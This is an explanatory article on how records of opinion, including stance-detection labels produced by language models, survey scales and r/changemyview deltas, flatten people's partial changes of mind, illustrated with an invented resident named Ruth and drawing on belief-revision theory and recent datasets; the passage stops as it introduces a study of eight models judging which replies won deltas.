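# How language models represent people's partial changes of mind

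## What is a partial change of mind, and how can a record of it go wrong?

A person partially changes their mind about a claim when their view of it shifts but they don't adopt the opposite view. People often do this by becoming less sure, adding a condition or admitting that the other side has a point. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now sort comments into for and against, stand in for survey respondents, summarise public consultations and draft statements for groups that disagree. These tasks all depend on recording what people think, and in any of them a model can turn a partial change into something simpler.

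In an invented example, Ruth wants her town to close its high street to cars. At a residents' meeting, she listens to a neighbour who cannot walk far and a shopkeeper who fears for his trade. Afterwards she says that she would still close the street, but only if disabled drivers can get in, and that she is less sure than before about the effect on shops. Three people write this up. The first writes that Ruth supports the closure provided that disabled drivers are exempt, and now has doubts about trade. The second writes that the meeting turned her against the closure, and the third writes that she supports it. The first report is accurate. The second overstates the change, and a council using it to count supporters would wrongly leave Ruth out. The third is true but omits her new doubts and the exemption on which her support depends.

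Ruth's *position* is everything she thinks about the claim, including how sure she is, her conditions and her reasons. Her *stance* is only the direction: for, against or neither. The meeting changed her position but not her stance. A *reversal* is a change from holding a view to holding its opposite. *Flattening* means replacing a partial revision with a simpler record, either through *overstated change*, as in the second report, or *missed change*, as in the third. A related fault is a *pull toward the middle*, a tendency to give people more neutral positions than they hold. An example would be a write-up that described Ruth as undecided.

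Ruth could have partly changed her mind in other ways. She might only have become less confident. She might have suspended judgment, deciding that she couldn't yet say whether the closure was a good idea. She might have narrowed her claim to Saturdays, or to the stretch beside the market. She might have made a *concession*, granting that the shopkeeper had a good point while keeping her overall view. Or she might have stayed just as firmly in favour but changed her reason from cleaner air to safer crossings. That last case hardly looks like a change of mind, and no record of stance could show it. In real speech, people combine these kinds of change. Ruth's one remark both adds a condition and expresses less confidence.

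### Giving up a view and taking up its opposite

Logicians have a precise account of the difference between dropping a belief and reversing it. In the dominant theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets it out, a person's beliefs form a set of sentences, K, which already contains everything that follows logically from it. The theory goes by the name AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It has three operations:

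- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes the sentence p, along with enough else that p no longer follows from what remains.
- *Expansion*, K + p, adds p and removes nothing.
- *Revision*, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

A formula named after the philosopher Isaac Levi defines the third operation in terms of the other two: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ¬p means "not p". To accept a new belief, a person first gives up its denial and then adds it.

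Suppose Ruth believes p, the sentence "closing the high street would be good for the town". To reach the opposite belief, she has to give up p, a step called contraction, and then add ¬p. After the first step she is in a non-committed state, believing neither p nor ¬p. If she stops there, she has gone halfway to a reversal, and a note-taker who writes "opposed" records a second step she hasn't taken.

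Later work on the theory covers more of Ruth's options. In *selective revision*, a person accepts only part of what she hears. The formula is K ∘ p = K * f(p), where f picks out part of the incoming claim, normally something that follows from it. If the shopkeeper says that the closure will strand disabled drivers and ruin the shops, Ruth may accept the first claim but not the second. Other operations change only how firmly a person holds a belief. They move the belief up or down a ranking of which beliefs she would give up last, without adding or removing any. She will give up a belief sooner in response to a later argument if it has moved down the ranking, so missing that change can matter even when lists of her beliefs before and after would be identical.

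Similarly, people's reasons matter because they can affect how beliefs change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men, Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will back a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party backs it. A record of only their conclusions would show no difference between them. But when both learn that the party will not back the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, and Bob now expects her not to.

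A record can also go wrong when a person gives up a view and later accepts a weaker form of it, if the record then restores the original view. For example, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, discovers that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any child. A reliable source then tells the reader that she did have a child. The reader should now believe only that, and not that she had a son and a daughter. Yet under Recovery, the most disputed of the AGM postulates, both of those beliefs would return.

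This account describes an ideal reasoner who sees every consequence of her beliefs. It defines the kinds of change, but experiments are needed to find out how often real people make each kind.

### Mixed views and missing views

"Neutral" is too crude a word for the state in the middle. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, argues that suspending judgment is an attitude of its own, and more than the lack of a belief either way. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgment about it. Thinking about a question is not enough to suspend judgment on it either. Friedman imagines two readers who consider whether Friedman's mother sat on the jury in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. One sees that she has no evidence at all and suspends judgment. The other starts to work it out, but the plumber calls him away and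 he drops the question. Neither has a belief about the answer, but only the first has settled on an attitude toward the question. Friedman also allows that a person who suspends judgment may favour one answer without having decided on it. If Ruth had left the meeting undecided but leaning toward the closure, a record of "neutral" would have omitted her leaning, and "no opinion" would also have omitted the thinking she did that evening.

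*Ambivalence*, which means having reasons or feelings on both sides, is different again. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists measured attitudes along one line from negative to positive, with neutral in between. *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence* (Priester and Petty, 1996) opens with Hamlet, who longs for death and dreads it. A mark near the middle of the line would hide this conflict, but measuring the two sides separately captures it. The psychologist Kaplan proposed a formula in 1972 that defines ambivalence as (P + N) − |P − N|, where P is the number of positive reactions and N is the number of negative ones. This equals twice the smaller number. A person with five reactions on each side scores 10, and a person with none on either side scores 0, though both sit at the midpoint of the single line.

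The same arithmetic can measure the size of a concession. Suppose Ruth arrives with five reactions in favour of the closure and none against, and leaves with the same five plus two against. Her ambivalence rises from 0 to 4, while her balance falls from 5 to 3, still in favour of closing the street. However, someone can list arguments on both sides and feel little or no conflict. In an earlier comparison that Priester and Petty cite, four such formulas correlated with people's own reports of feeling torn at between 0.21 and 0.40, with Kaplan's at 0.32.

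People who pick the middle option in a survey may have no opinion rather than a moderate one. *Middle alternatives revisited* describes a 2008 survey in Britain that asked people about the European Commission's performance, nanotechnology or genetically modified food, and then asked everyone who had answered "neither/nor" to explain. Only 16%, 13% and 25% respectively said their opinion was right in the middle. Most had no opinion. Once the researchers had also sorted the answers people gave in their own words, the share without an opinion came to between three quarters and nine tenths. Printing "don't know" on the answer card in a second survey, on two of the topics, did not reduce the share of people who chose the middle option.

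The researchers chose obscure topics to find enough people without opinions, so those shares probably don't apply to a question that people have just spent an evening discussing. That question would probably get fewer empty answers and more mixed ones, though this is an inference. The follow-up question also had no option for people who were torn. On genetically modified food, three people could express this only by rejecting both explanations offered and describing a balance of good and bad, or saying that it depended.

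### What a cut-off does

Most records of opinion sort a continuous quantity into a few categories, and the boundaries between categories introduce errors. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of small-group discussions, uses a six-point scale from "certainly disagree" (1) through "lean disagree" (3) and "lean agree" (4) to "certainly agree" (6). Three people move on this scale as follows.

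| Move | Steps | Two labels: 1–3 disagree, 4–6 agree | Three labels: 1–2 disagree, 3–4 neutral, 5–6 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | 2 | Agree, agree: no change | Agree, neutral: a loss of support |
| 4 to 3 | 1 | Agree, disagree: reversal | Neutral, neutral: no change |
| 6 to 1 | 5 | Agree, disagree: reversal | Agree, disagree: reversal |

A record with only two labels shows no change for the person who went from certainty to a leaning, even though she moved twice as far as the person who went from 4 to 3. The second person crossed the line between the labels, so "reversal" gives the right direction, but it badly overstates the size of the change because someone who moved the full length of the scale would get the same entry.

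Adding a third label, neutral, separates those two people but creates other errors. A step from 4 to 3 no longer shows, because both points count as neutral. The person who went from 6 to 4 is also recorded as neutral despite still leaning toward agreeing, so the labels shift the record toward the middle even if no one misreads anything. A step from 5 to 4 also gets the same entry as a move from 6 to 3. Keeping all six points would remove these errors, but it would not capture Ruth's exemption, because the scale has no place for a condition.

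Some good current research uses cut-offs of this sort. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot argue openly against people's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. One conversation moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, averaged over three questions. To put that in perspective, the researchers recoded one of the questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot, counting support as a vote for and neutral or opposed answers as votes against. Measured this way, the effect was 21 percentage points.

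The recoding is fair for its purpose, since a ballot has two boxes, and Velez and colleagues report both figures. But the second figure can mislead when quoted alone, because it sounds as though one person in five changed sides. Under this coding, a supporter who became neutral counts as a lost vote, while an opponent who became neutral counts as no change. The figure doesn't show how many people went all the way from support to opposition, or the other way.

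Averages hide the same thing even when nobody applies a cutoff. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) presents four graphs with the same average effect. In the first, every individual gets the same small effect. In the second, the effect varies a little but is never negative. In the third, it varies a lot and is sometimes negative. In the fourth, it is zero for nearly everyone and large for a few. The paper's medical example is a drug that raises survival from 30% to 55%. Each patient either lives or dies, so the 25-point increase describes the group and not any one patient. Of 1,000 patients, 300 might have lived anyway, 450 might die regardless, and the drug might save the other 250. The average would be the same if the drug saved 350 and killed 100.

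Opinions allow more patterns than survival does, because a person can change their mind partway. If a group's average opinion shifts by 20 points on a 100-point scale, everyone may have moved 20 points, or one person in five may have moved the full 100 while the rest didn't move. Starting points matter too. If everyone dropped from 80 to 60, nobody crossed the midpoint, but if everyone dropped from 60 to 40, they all did. If one person in five dropped from 100 to 0 and the rest didn't move, a fifth of the group reversed their opinion. The average shift is 20 points in every case, so telling the cases apart requires a before-and-after reading for each person.

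### Measuring direction and distance separately

Researchers took such readings from 304 Americans in an online experiment published in November 2025. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that they fixed their plan of analysis before collecting the data. Each participant judged 24 claims, some factual and some drawn from a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to challenge. For each claim, participants set a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI-written response and set the slider again. The responses varied in how much detail they gave and how confident they sounded.

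The researchers computed two numbers from each pair of readings, x₁ and x₂, on a scale from −50 to 50 with the midpoint at zero. *Belief switch* is 1 if the readings lie on opposite sides of zero (x₁ · x₂ < 0) and 0 otherwise. *Belief shift* is a · (x₂ − x₁), where a is 1 if the AI took the positive side and −1 if it took the negative side, so a positive shift means movement toward the AI's side. After reading an opposing response, someone who drops from 40 to 10 has a switch of 0 and a shift of 30, while someone who goes from 5 to −5 has a switch of 1 and a shift of 10.

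In 21.0% of responses, people switched to the AI's side. In 9.0% they still disagreed with it but were less sure, and in 28.7% they already agreed with it and became surer. In 22.1% they did not move, and in the remaining 19.3% they moved away from the AI. A record of switches alone would show no change in the second and third groups, so it would miss movement toward the AI in 37.7% of all responses.

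The choice of measure also changed a conclusion. The average shift was 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after neutrally worded ones and 13.2 after highly confident ones, and both of the higher figures were statistically significantly above the first. Switches rose reliably only with the neutral wording. An experimenter who had counted only switches would have found no effect of confident language, although it had moved people's convictions.

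In one result, people who disagreed with the AI and then moved toward it switched sides more than twice as often as they merely weakened their original view, so partial revisions don't always far outnumber reversals. The study's design probably explains some of this. The slider could not rest on the midpoint, so even someone who had become completely unsure had to choose a side. Many of the claims were facts that few people know, and the AI was always right about those. People who held their first answer weakly also moved further. Switching sides could also take only a small shift, though the researchers saw a minor peak at shifts of about 50 points, where people had changed sides. Still, reversals do happen, and a model that reported every change as small would also be wrong.

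This experiment had participants report their own beliefs rather than having a model report them. It shows how much information can be lost when a slider response is reduced to a two-word record.

### Four jobs, four openings for error

A model may represent people by labelling, simulating, summarising or mediating, and a model that is good at one of these tasks may not be good at another. In labelling, it reads what someone wrote and picks a category such as "for" or "against". Someone chose the categories in advance, so the labels contain the errors that come from dividing opinions at a cut-off, and the model adds more when it misreads the text.

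Simulating is closer to forecasting. The model receives some facts about a real person and answers as that person would, which makes it a *simulated participant*. If it is asked how Ruth will feel after the meeting, it has to guess how far her view will change, because it has no remark of hers to interpret. It may overestimate or underestimate the change.

A summary of Ruth's view needs no scale, but it can drop qualifiers such as "only if" and "less sure" and still read well. A mediating model goes further by drafting wording that people on several sides might accept. If it mistakes her remark about the shops for agreement with the shopkeeper, the error will appear in a statement that other people will read as hers, and she can correct it only if somebody shows her the draft.

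## What do stance-detection systems record when a view is mixed?

A *stance detection* system takes a text and a target, which can be a person, a policy or a claim, and returns one label for the author's stance toward that target. For example, Ruth's remark "Exhaust fumes are ruining the high street" should get the label "favour" for the target "closing the high street to cars", although it never mentions a closure. It should get "against" if the target is "keeping the high street open to traffic". Many earlier systems learned the task from thousands of hand-labelled examples, but a general-purpose language model can do it from a prompt that defines the labels and asks for one.

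The usual label set goes back to *SemEval-2016 Task 6*, a competition for research teams. Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2016) asked the teams to build systems that could decide from a tweet whether its author was in favour of a target or against it, or whether neither inference was likely.

*A Dataset for Detecting Stance in Tweets*, by Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, describes a questionnaire that had two options in place of that third label. Annotators could choose "neutral" only if a tweet gave some evidence of neutrality, and the instructions listed partial support combined with partial opposition as one reason to choose it. The other option was for tweets with no clue to the author's stance. The researchers' example of a neutral tweet says Hillary Clinton has strengths and weaknesses, and its author could vote either way. Less than 0.1% of the data received the neutral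 label, so the researchers merged the two options into "neither".

The merger made sense for those tweets. Mohammad and colleagues had found the tweets through hashtags, sampling equally from hashtags that supported a target, opposed it or did neither. People who end a tweet with a campaign slogan probably hold fewer mixed views than people who have just listened to their neighbours. But later researchers kept a single middle category for comments and conversations, where mixed views may be more common.

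*Op-Fed* (2025), a dataset of central-bank transcripts, also describes a second family of labels. When the target is a whole statement such as "We should disband NATO", the labels are often "agree", "disagree", "discuss" and "unrelated". These labels separate people who address the question from people who talk about something else, but there is still no label for someone who partly agrees.

### What "neutral" has to hold

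Datasets define "neutral" differently. *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced ZS-CSD, a set of 17,063 samples from discussions on the Chinese social network Weibo. Its annotators used "neutral" both for people who neither supported nor opposed the target and for comments unrelated to it. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of deliberation, uses "neutral/unclear/mixed" as its middle label. *Embracing Diversity* (2025) has a separate label, "not-about", for irrelevant text.

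Four of Ruth's neighbours could therefore all be labelled neutral. One doesn't mind what happens to the street. Another badly wants cleaner air but fears for the shops. A third reports that a survey found residents evenly split, and a fourth complains about the bins. Only the second is ambivalent, so you couldn't tell from a count of neutral labels how many people had mixed views.

The neutral category can be very large. *Disagreement is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows* (2025) used a language model to label 2.13 million host–guest exchanges from 21,000 episodes. The model marked 53.6% as neutral, 30.4% as agreement and 16.0% as disagreement, and it was right 89% of the time on a hand-checked sample. Even so, a shift from open disagreement to partial agreement could raise the neutral share, just as a shift to small talk would.

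Human annotators also disagree most often about whether a text belongs in this category. In *Mawqif-XT* (2026), a dataset of Arabic tweets, 66.12% of the disagreements over stance were between "none" and one of the two sides. For *Beyond Polarization*, four graduate students labelled 40 statements, and all four agreed on only 15. Most of their disagreements were also between the middle label and one of the sides. Some of these texts were probably vague, so the figures do not measure how people handle mixed views in particular.

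Recent models show a similar pattern on conversations. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, ran several models on the 2,584 test items in ZS-CSD. Their prompt defined "neutral" as text that has no discernible stance, is unrelated, only gives information or is too ambiguous to put on a side. The table below gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine how often a model is right when it uses a label with the share of that label's true cases it finds.

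| | F1, against | F1, favour | F1, neutral | Errors between favour and against | Errors involving neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 79.5 | 82.7 | 58.7 | 35 | 620 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.8 | 77.5 | 64.0 | 101 | 609 |

GPT-5.6 rarely mistook a supporter for an opponent. Nearly 95% of its errors involved the neutral label, but the counts don't separate cases where it labeled supporters or opponents as neutral from cases where it assigned a side to neutral people. Both models ran with their reasoning modes off and might do better with them on.

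On VAST, a dataset of single English texts, GPT-5.6 scored 82.1 on neutral, higher than on either side, so neutral isn't always the hardest label. Unrelated text may be easy to spot when there is no conversation to follow, though that is a guess. Neither dataset has a class for mixed views, so a high neutral score could come entirely from recognising unrelated text. Li and colleagues also found that every model did worse on ZS-CSD when the target was a full claim than when it was a noun phrase, and suggest that claims are harder because they more often contain negations and conditions. GPT-5.6's average F1 over the three labels was 70.7 on claims and 78.0 on noun phrases.

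### Reading a change of mind from a row of labels

In a conversation, a stance-detection system usually labels one remark at a time, using earlier remarks only to interpret the current one. To find out whether someone changed their mind, a researcher compares the labels on that person's successive remarks.

Suppose Ruth makes four remarks at the residents' meeting. The shopkeeper speaks after the first, and the conversation moves to other topics before she returns to the subject.

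| Ruth's remark | Plausible label | Her position at that point |
|---|---|---|
| "We should close the street. The fumes are awful." | Favour | For |
| "You're right, closing it could cost you customers. I hadn't thought enough about that." | Against or neutral | For, with a new doubt about trade |
| "The number 9 bus is always late, too." | Neutral | The same |
| "I'd still close it, so long as disabled drivers can get in." | Favour | For, with a doubt and a condition |

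Ruth's second remark is a concession. Li and colleagues gave one of their models, a specialised system called Jev, a definition of "against" that includes criticising the target or arguing against it, and Ruth has just described a drawback of the closure. A labeller following this definition could justify labelling her remark "against". Anyone who compared only the first two labels would then record a reversal, and if the transcript stopped there, Ruth would be recorded as an opponent. If the remark were labelled "neutral" instead, she would appear to have dropped her support. Someone who compared the first label with the last would find no change, and so miss both the doubt and the condition.

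Even when each label describes its own remark fairly, it can be a mistake to read the row of labels as a history of Ruth's opinion. A model that used her earlier remarks well might recognise the concession and keep the label at "favour", which would record her stance correctly but leave out her doubt. Published scores by class don't separate concessions from other remarks, so it isn't clear how often real systems mislabel concessions.

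Some researchers ask a model whether a person's stance has changed. *LiFT* (2026), which covers series of posts by one author, uses a prompt that defines a switch as a post that "explicitly reverses or contradicts an earlier stance". The only other label is for posts consistent with the earlier stance. Ruth's exemption for disabled drivers fits that label better, so the correct answer under these rules would be "no switch". That answer describes her stance correctly but doesn't record that she revised it.

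*StanceFlip* (2026) tracks stance as a state that runs through a conversation, with a reason for each state and a trigger for each change. In its own comparison, none of six earlier benchmarks did this. Its automated pipeline matched human stance labels 86.4% of the time. But if the only states are for, against and neutral, the pipeline still has to label a concession as one of them.

A shift to neutral is particularly hard to interpret. *TruthStance* (2026) follows people who contributed at least five times to a conversation on the social network Truth Social. Those who began by supporting the opening post often moved to neutral in later turns, while those who began by opposing it mostly stayed opposed. The supporters may have softened, or their later replies may have had less to do with the opening post. *TruthStance* offers topic drift as a possible explanation for a similar trend across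 all replies.

In *Not All or None*, Xiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used the model GPT-4o-mini to identify utterances that were irrelevant to their target. It classified 56.5% of the utterances in ZS-CSD as irrelevant, and 60.9% of those in an English set of Reddit conversations where the target was Joe Biden. With so many irrelevant utterances, a supporter's label could change from "favour" to "neutral" without the supporter reconsidering anything.

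Giving a model the whole conversation doesn't reliably help either. When the target was Tesla, the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 66.7% with only the final remark to 50.0% with the full history. Xiang and colleagues therefore built a method that chooses which earlier remarks to use. It first computes the entropy of the model's probabilities for the three labels, H = −Σ p log p, which is high when the model is unsure. For example, using natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of about 0.39, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give about 0.94. If the entropy is above 0.6, the method goes backward through the earlier remarks and keeps each one only if adding it doesn't raise the entropy.

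This method works well for finding a direction. Averaged over the models tested on the English and Chinese sets, it raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points compared with using the final remark alone, and by 5.7 points compared with using the full conversation. It might even recover Ruth's concession, because her earlier call to close the street would make "favour" more certain. But the method discards earlier remarks that make the label less certain, and a speaker's doubts could easily do that. The researchers did not test this, but selecting for the clearest side seems likely to lose some of the evidence that a view is mixed.

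### Direction without size

A label can also describe a change rather than a position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had Americans discuss controversial topics with a chatbot that began by opposing their view. The researchers then gave another model, GPT-4.1, each person's full sequence of messages, arranged in pairs with the chatbot's reply in between. GPT-4.1 labelled each pair by whether the person had come to agree more with the motion, come to disagree more, or kept the same stance.

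This suits partial revisions better than comparing "favour" and "against", since someone can agree less without becoming an opponent. On people's messages, the classifier matched human labels 90.3% of the time. But it doesn't record how far anyone moved. A supporter who becomes slightly less sure and one who joins the other side both get "disagree more", and the researchers' chart of changes over time counts the two together.

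Stance labels can also omit the conditions a person attaches to their support. In one exchange about whether online platforms should use identity documents to check people's ages, the chatbot suggested that an independent organisation could oversee the checks. The participant replied that a well-vetted organisation would ease concerns, and that it should register with the government, be non-profit and non-partisan, and uphold free speech. GPT-4.1 labelled this as a change toward agreeing with the motion. The direction looks right, but the participant's support may have depended on those four requirements, which the label cannot record.

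Statistics built on the labels have the same problem. Among the 73 people who reported changing their opinion, 83% of chatbot messages that asked about real organisations or sources preceded a change of stance. This figure would be the same if every change were slight, so it does not show that such questions are very persuasive.

The participants' own ratings moved very little overall. On a five-point scale, people who talked to the standard chatbot moved by an average of 0.87 points in one direction or the other. Those who only read a fixed statement moved by 0.75, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet the classifier found changes during the conversations, especially early on. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people reconsidered their views and then often reaffirmed them. That may be right, but the classifier could also have treated passing concessions as changes of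 stance. Participants rated their opinions only before and after the conversations, so their ratings can't show which happened. The researchers also merged a nine-point scale into five points, which hid any drop from 7 to 6.

### Finer labels

A system can record more of a mixed view by dividing the target into parts. *How Different, or Different How?* (Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel, 2026) compared two ways of recording views on animal hunting. The first was a five-point scale from strongly against to strongly for. The second was a *stance vector*, which labels a view as against, neutral or for on each of five concepts. Two people could be equally far from a third on the scale but disagree with that person about different concepts, and the vector would show which ones.

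For Ruth, the concepts might include air quality, access for disabled drivers and trade. Before the meeting, her labels could be "for" on air quality, "neutral" on access and "for" on trade. Afterwards, access could change to "for" and trade to "neutral". The distance formula adds two for each concept whose label changes, one for the old label and one for the new, so Ruth would have moved by four, though she might not have moved at all on the five-point scale.

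Five concepts give 3⁵ = 243 possible vectors, of which 35 occurred among the 364 opinions in the hunting collection. But someone has to choose the concepts in advance. Tarvirdians and colleagues ranked 100 candidates by statistical measures, and one of the five they kept was simply "good". A vector also can't record conditions, so it could show that Ruth now cares about disabled access but not that her support depends on it. Neutral labels are still unstable within a vector, and 10 of 25 changed when the researchers measured participants' stances a second time.

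Other schemes record doubt about the label itself. In *SCRum-9* (2025), which covers replies to rumours on X, annotators rate their confidence in each label and must add a second choice when that rating is 3 or lower. *Embracing Diversity* trains models on *soft labels*, which preserve the spread of annotators' answers. If three people out of five chose "favour" and two chose "neutral", a soft label could record 60% "favour" and 40% "neutral" instead of only the majority answer.

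These schemes keep information that a majority vote would discard, but an annotator's doubt about Ruth's view is different from Ruth's own doubt. Annotators may all be confident that Ruth is torn if she says so plainly, and they may disagree about a sarcastic joke she makes even though she is certain of her view.

Annotators can also be asked directly whether a view is mixed. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark of models' political stances, includes guidelines for working out why three stance-detection methods disagree. Annotators mark whether agreement or disagreement is "weak, qualified, hesitant, or mixed", and they mark refusals to take a stance separately. They judge text written by models, not people, and the question is used to explain errors rather than to produce the main labels. Annotators of human conversations could still be asked the same question.

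### The case for coarse labels

There are good reasons to use coarse labels. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to talk six language models out of correct answers to yes/no questions, and counted a change of belief only when the answer flipped. They chose this measure because it is precise and reproducible over thousands of cases, and because the correct answers in their source datasets are also yes or no. They acknowledge that it misses graded beliefs. They studied what models say they believe, not how models report people's views, but the same reasons apply to labels for people.

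In a second version of the experiment, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. When a model eventually changed its answer, its confidence started at an average of 4.2 and fell from round to round before the change. A measure that records only the answers would miss this decline.

But asking for confidence also made the models easier to persuade, on average, in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. When Qwen 2.5-7B judged possible hate speech, for example, its resistance score fell from 61.1% to 4.9%. So measuring a view more finely can change it, which is a reason for care when interviewing someone. This doesn't apply to labelling a finished transcript, because an extra label can't affect what the speaker already said.

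High agreement among annotators is another argument for coarse labels. On ZS-CSD, Ding and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, which is high for a measure that corrects for chance agreement. But some of the agreement in this field comes from leaving out difficult texts. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) set aside the 28% of items on which fewer than 60% of annotators agreed, which raised average agreement from 73.1% to 81.9%. This is a sensible way to get clean training data, but if mixed views are among the harder texts to label, it would remove them disproportionately.

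Ratings of the 40 deliberation statements in *Beyond Polarization* suggest that using three labels doesn't guarantee agreement when people are discussing an issue seriously. The raters' agreement was 0.40 on a measure that treats every mismatch alike, and 0.56 on one that treats support versus neutral as a smaller mismatch than support versus opposition. Both figures are rough because there were so few statements, but they fit the idea that the raters often saw roughly the same position and placed the boundaries between labels differently.

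"Favour" and "against" mean much the same thing in most of these datasets, and a model like GPT-5.6 seldom confuses them, so researchers can compare how many people clearly support two policies. Comparisons of neutral shares are much less reliable because one dataset may count irrelevant remarks as neutral while another leaves them out.

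## Can models judge whether an argument changed someone's mind?

Stance labels come from annotators or models reading other people's words, but on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people mark their own changes of mind. A poster states a view, gives at least 500 characters of reasoning and invites strangers to argue against it. Posters must hold the view themselves, be open to changing it and be ready to start answering within three hours. When a reply changes their view, they respond to it with a Δ (*delta*) and explain what changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms each delta and keeps a leaderboard of recipients.

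In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) built a dataset from the forum's discussions between January 2013, when it opened, and August 2015. It contains about 20,600 discussions and 1.26 million posts and replies. They counted a reply as successful only if the person who wrote the original post gave it a delta. In one task, a program had to pick which of two similar replies to the same post had won the delta. A classifier that compared the wording of each reply with the wording of the post got 65.1% right, compared with 59.6% for one that relied on word counts.

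Researchers still use this collection, for example to study storytelling in arguments (*ARGUS*, 2026). The collection has an advantage over most records of opinion because each label comes from the person whose mind may have changed and applies to one particular argument.

### What earns a delta

A partial change of mind is enough for a delta. Under the forum's rules, which Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018) quote in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, anyone who has acknowledged or hinted that their view "has changed in some way" should award one. A direct reply only has to challenge one aspect of the post, "however minor", or ask a clarifying question. If Ruth had posted her call to close the high street, she would have needed to give one delta to the neighbour who persuaded her to exempt disabled drivers and another to the shopkeeper who made her less sure about trade, even though she still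 wanted the street closed.

Posters sometimes give several deltas for one view. Among posts that produced at least one delta, Tan and colleagues found an average of 1.5. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) describes a post arguing that the law should not treat massive companies and local businesses the same. The poster gave one delta to a reply about the difficulty of defining "large" and "small", another to a reply pointing out that the law already treats them differently, and a third to a reply warning that the proposal would hurt the people it was meant to help. These deltas can't each mark a full reversal of the same view. The three replies may have added up to a reversal, or each may have removed part of the view, and the deltas look identical either way.

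So a delta can stand for anything from a small amendment to a reversal. The second loss is of small shifts that posters don't report. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) warn that the delta almost certainly understates smaller shifts and probably misses private and delayed ones too. In *The language of opinion change on social media*, Monti, Aiello and colleagues (2022) counted 38,165 deltas among 3.69 million comments on social and political posts, or about 1%. Most of the other 99% probably changed nothing, since they include small talk and the posters' own replies, but the data don't distinguish comments that left a poster unmoved from those that left her slightly less sure.

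Posters can also award a delta to the wrong comment. *Attentive Interaction Model* (2018) describes posters who read a reply, talk to other people, and only then return to award that reply a delta. In such cases, some of the credit belongs to the later conversations.

Freeborn and colleagues divide successful persuasion into three kinds: full reversals, in which the poster explicitly abandons the original view; modifications, in which the poster revises or qualifies it; and concessions, in which the poster acknowledges good points without fully changing their mind. A study of partial revision would need a similar division. But their analysis uses the same yes/no mark as other studies, and they did not count how many deltas belong to each kind. No one else seems to have published a count either. In 2018, Musi and colleagues had similarly remarked that the available datasets labelled agreement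 and disagreement but neglected partial cases.

The forum requires an explanation with every delta, so the material for a count exists. In *What Gets Echoed?*, Atkinson, Srinivasan and Tan (2019) collected about 36,000 of these explanations, which average 80 words, to study which words people repeat when they explain why an argument persuaded them. They didn't sort the explanations by how much the poster's view had changed.

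### One delta, read closely

Atkinson and colleagues print an example, with the post and the winning reply abridged, that shows what such a count would involve. A poster claims that most hit music artists today are bad musicians. The poster says that the songs are repetitive, the lyrics are generic and most of the artists don't write their own material, though there are rare exceptions. The poster admits that this view is probably snobbish and asks whether the artists are good musicians or just good performers.

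The winning reply is that people listen to music for different purposes. Someone may listen alone on headphones and think about what a song means, or may want music for dancing or for a dinner party. Pop music works very well in some of these situations and badly in others, so it isn't inherently bad.

The poster awards a delta and writes, "I can see how pop music fills a certain purpose". The poster had never really thought of music as serving different purposes, and now guesses that an artist doesn't necessarily have to write the song. The poster adds in brackets that they still appreciate it when the artist does.

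| Part of the original view | After the delta |
|---|---|
| Hit songs are bad when judged simply as songs | Weakened: they may be good for some purposes |
| Good musicians write their own songs | Dropped as a requirement, kept as a preference |
| The songs are repetitive and the lyrics generic | Not mentioned |
| Most hit artists are bad musicians | Not mentioned |

The poster has given up some of the support for the claim without saying what they now think of the claim itself. They also don't answer the question about musicians and performers. Under the division that Freeborn and colleagues propose, a careful reader could call this either a modification or a concession, but calling it a full reversal would be hard to defend. The dataset records it only as a success. A summary that read "the poster now thinks that hit artists are good musicians" would be consistent with that label, even though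 the poster never wrote that.

Posters sometimes say how much their view changed. *Reddit’s r/changemyview is a template for how all online discussion should be* (The Next Web, 2019) describes an exchange in which a poster argued that hospitals should force overweight people to lose weight, just as they forcibly treat people with anorexia. A reply explained that hospitals admit people with anorexia because of immediate dangers such as dehydration and heart failure, and that they would also treat an overweight person in immediate danger. The poster gave a delta and said the reply addressed "a small part" of their thinking.

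### Eight models take the poster's place

In August 2026, Chen, Chen and Li published *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, which tests whether language models can tell which replies won deltas. They took 2,262 posts from Tan and colleagues' collection, each with at least one direct reply that had won a delta without further discussion. They paired each of these replies with a randomly chosen direct reply to the same post that had not won a delta. This gave them 3,016 pairs, or 6,032 replies.

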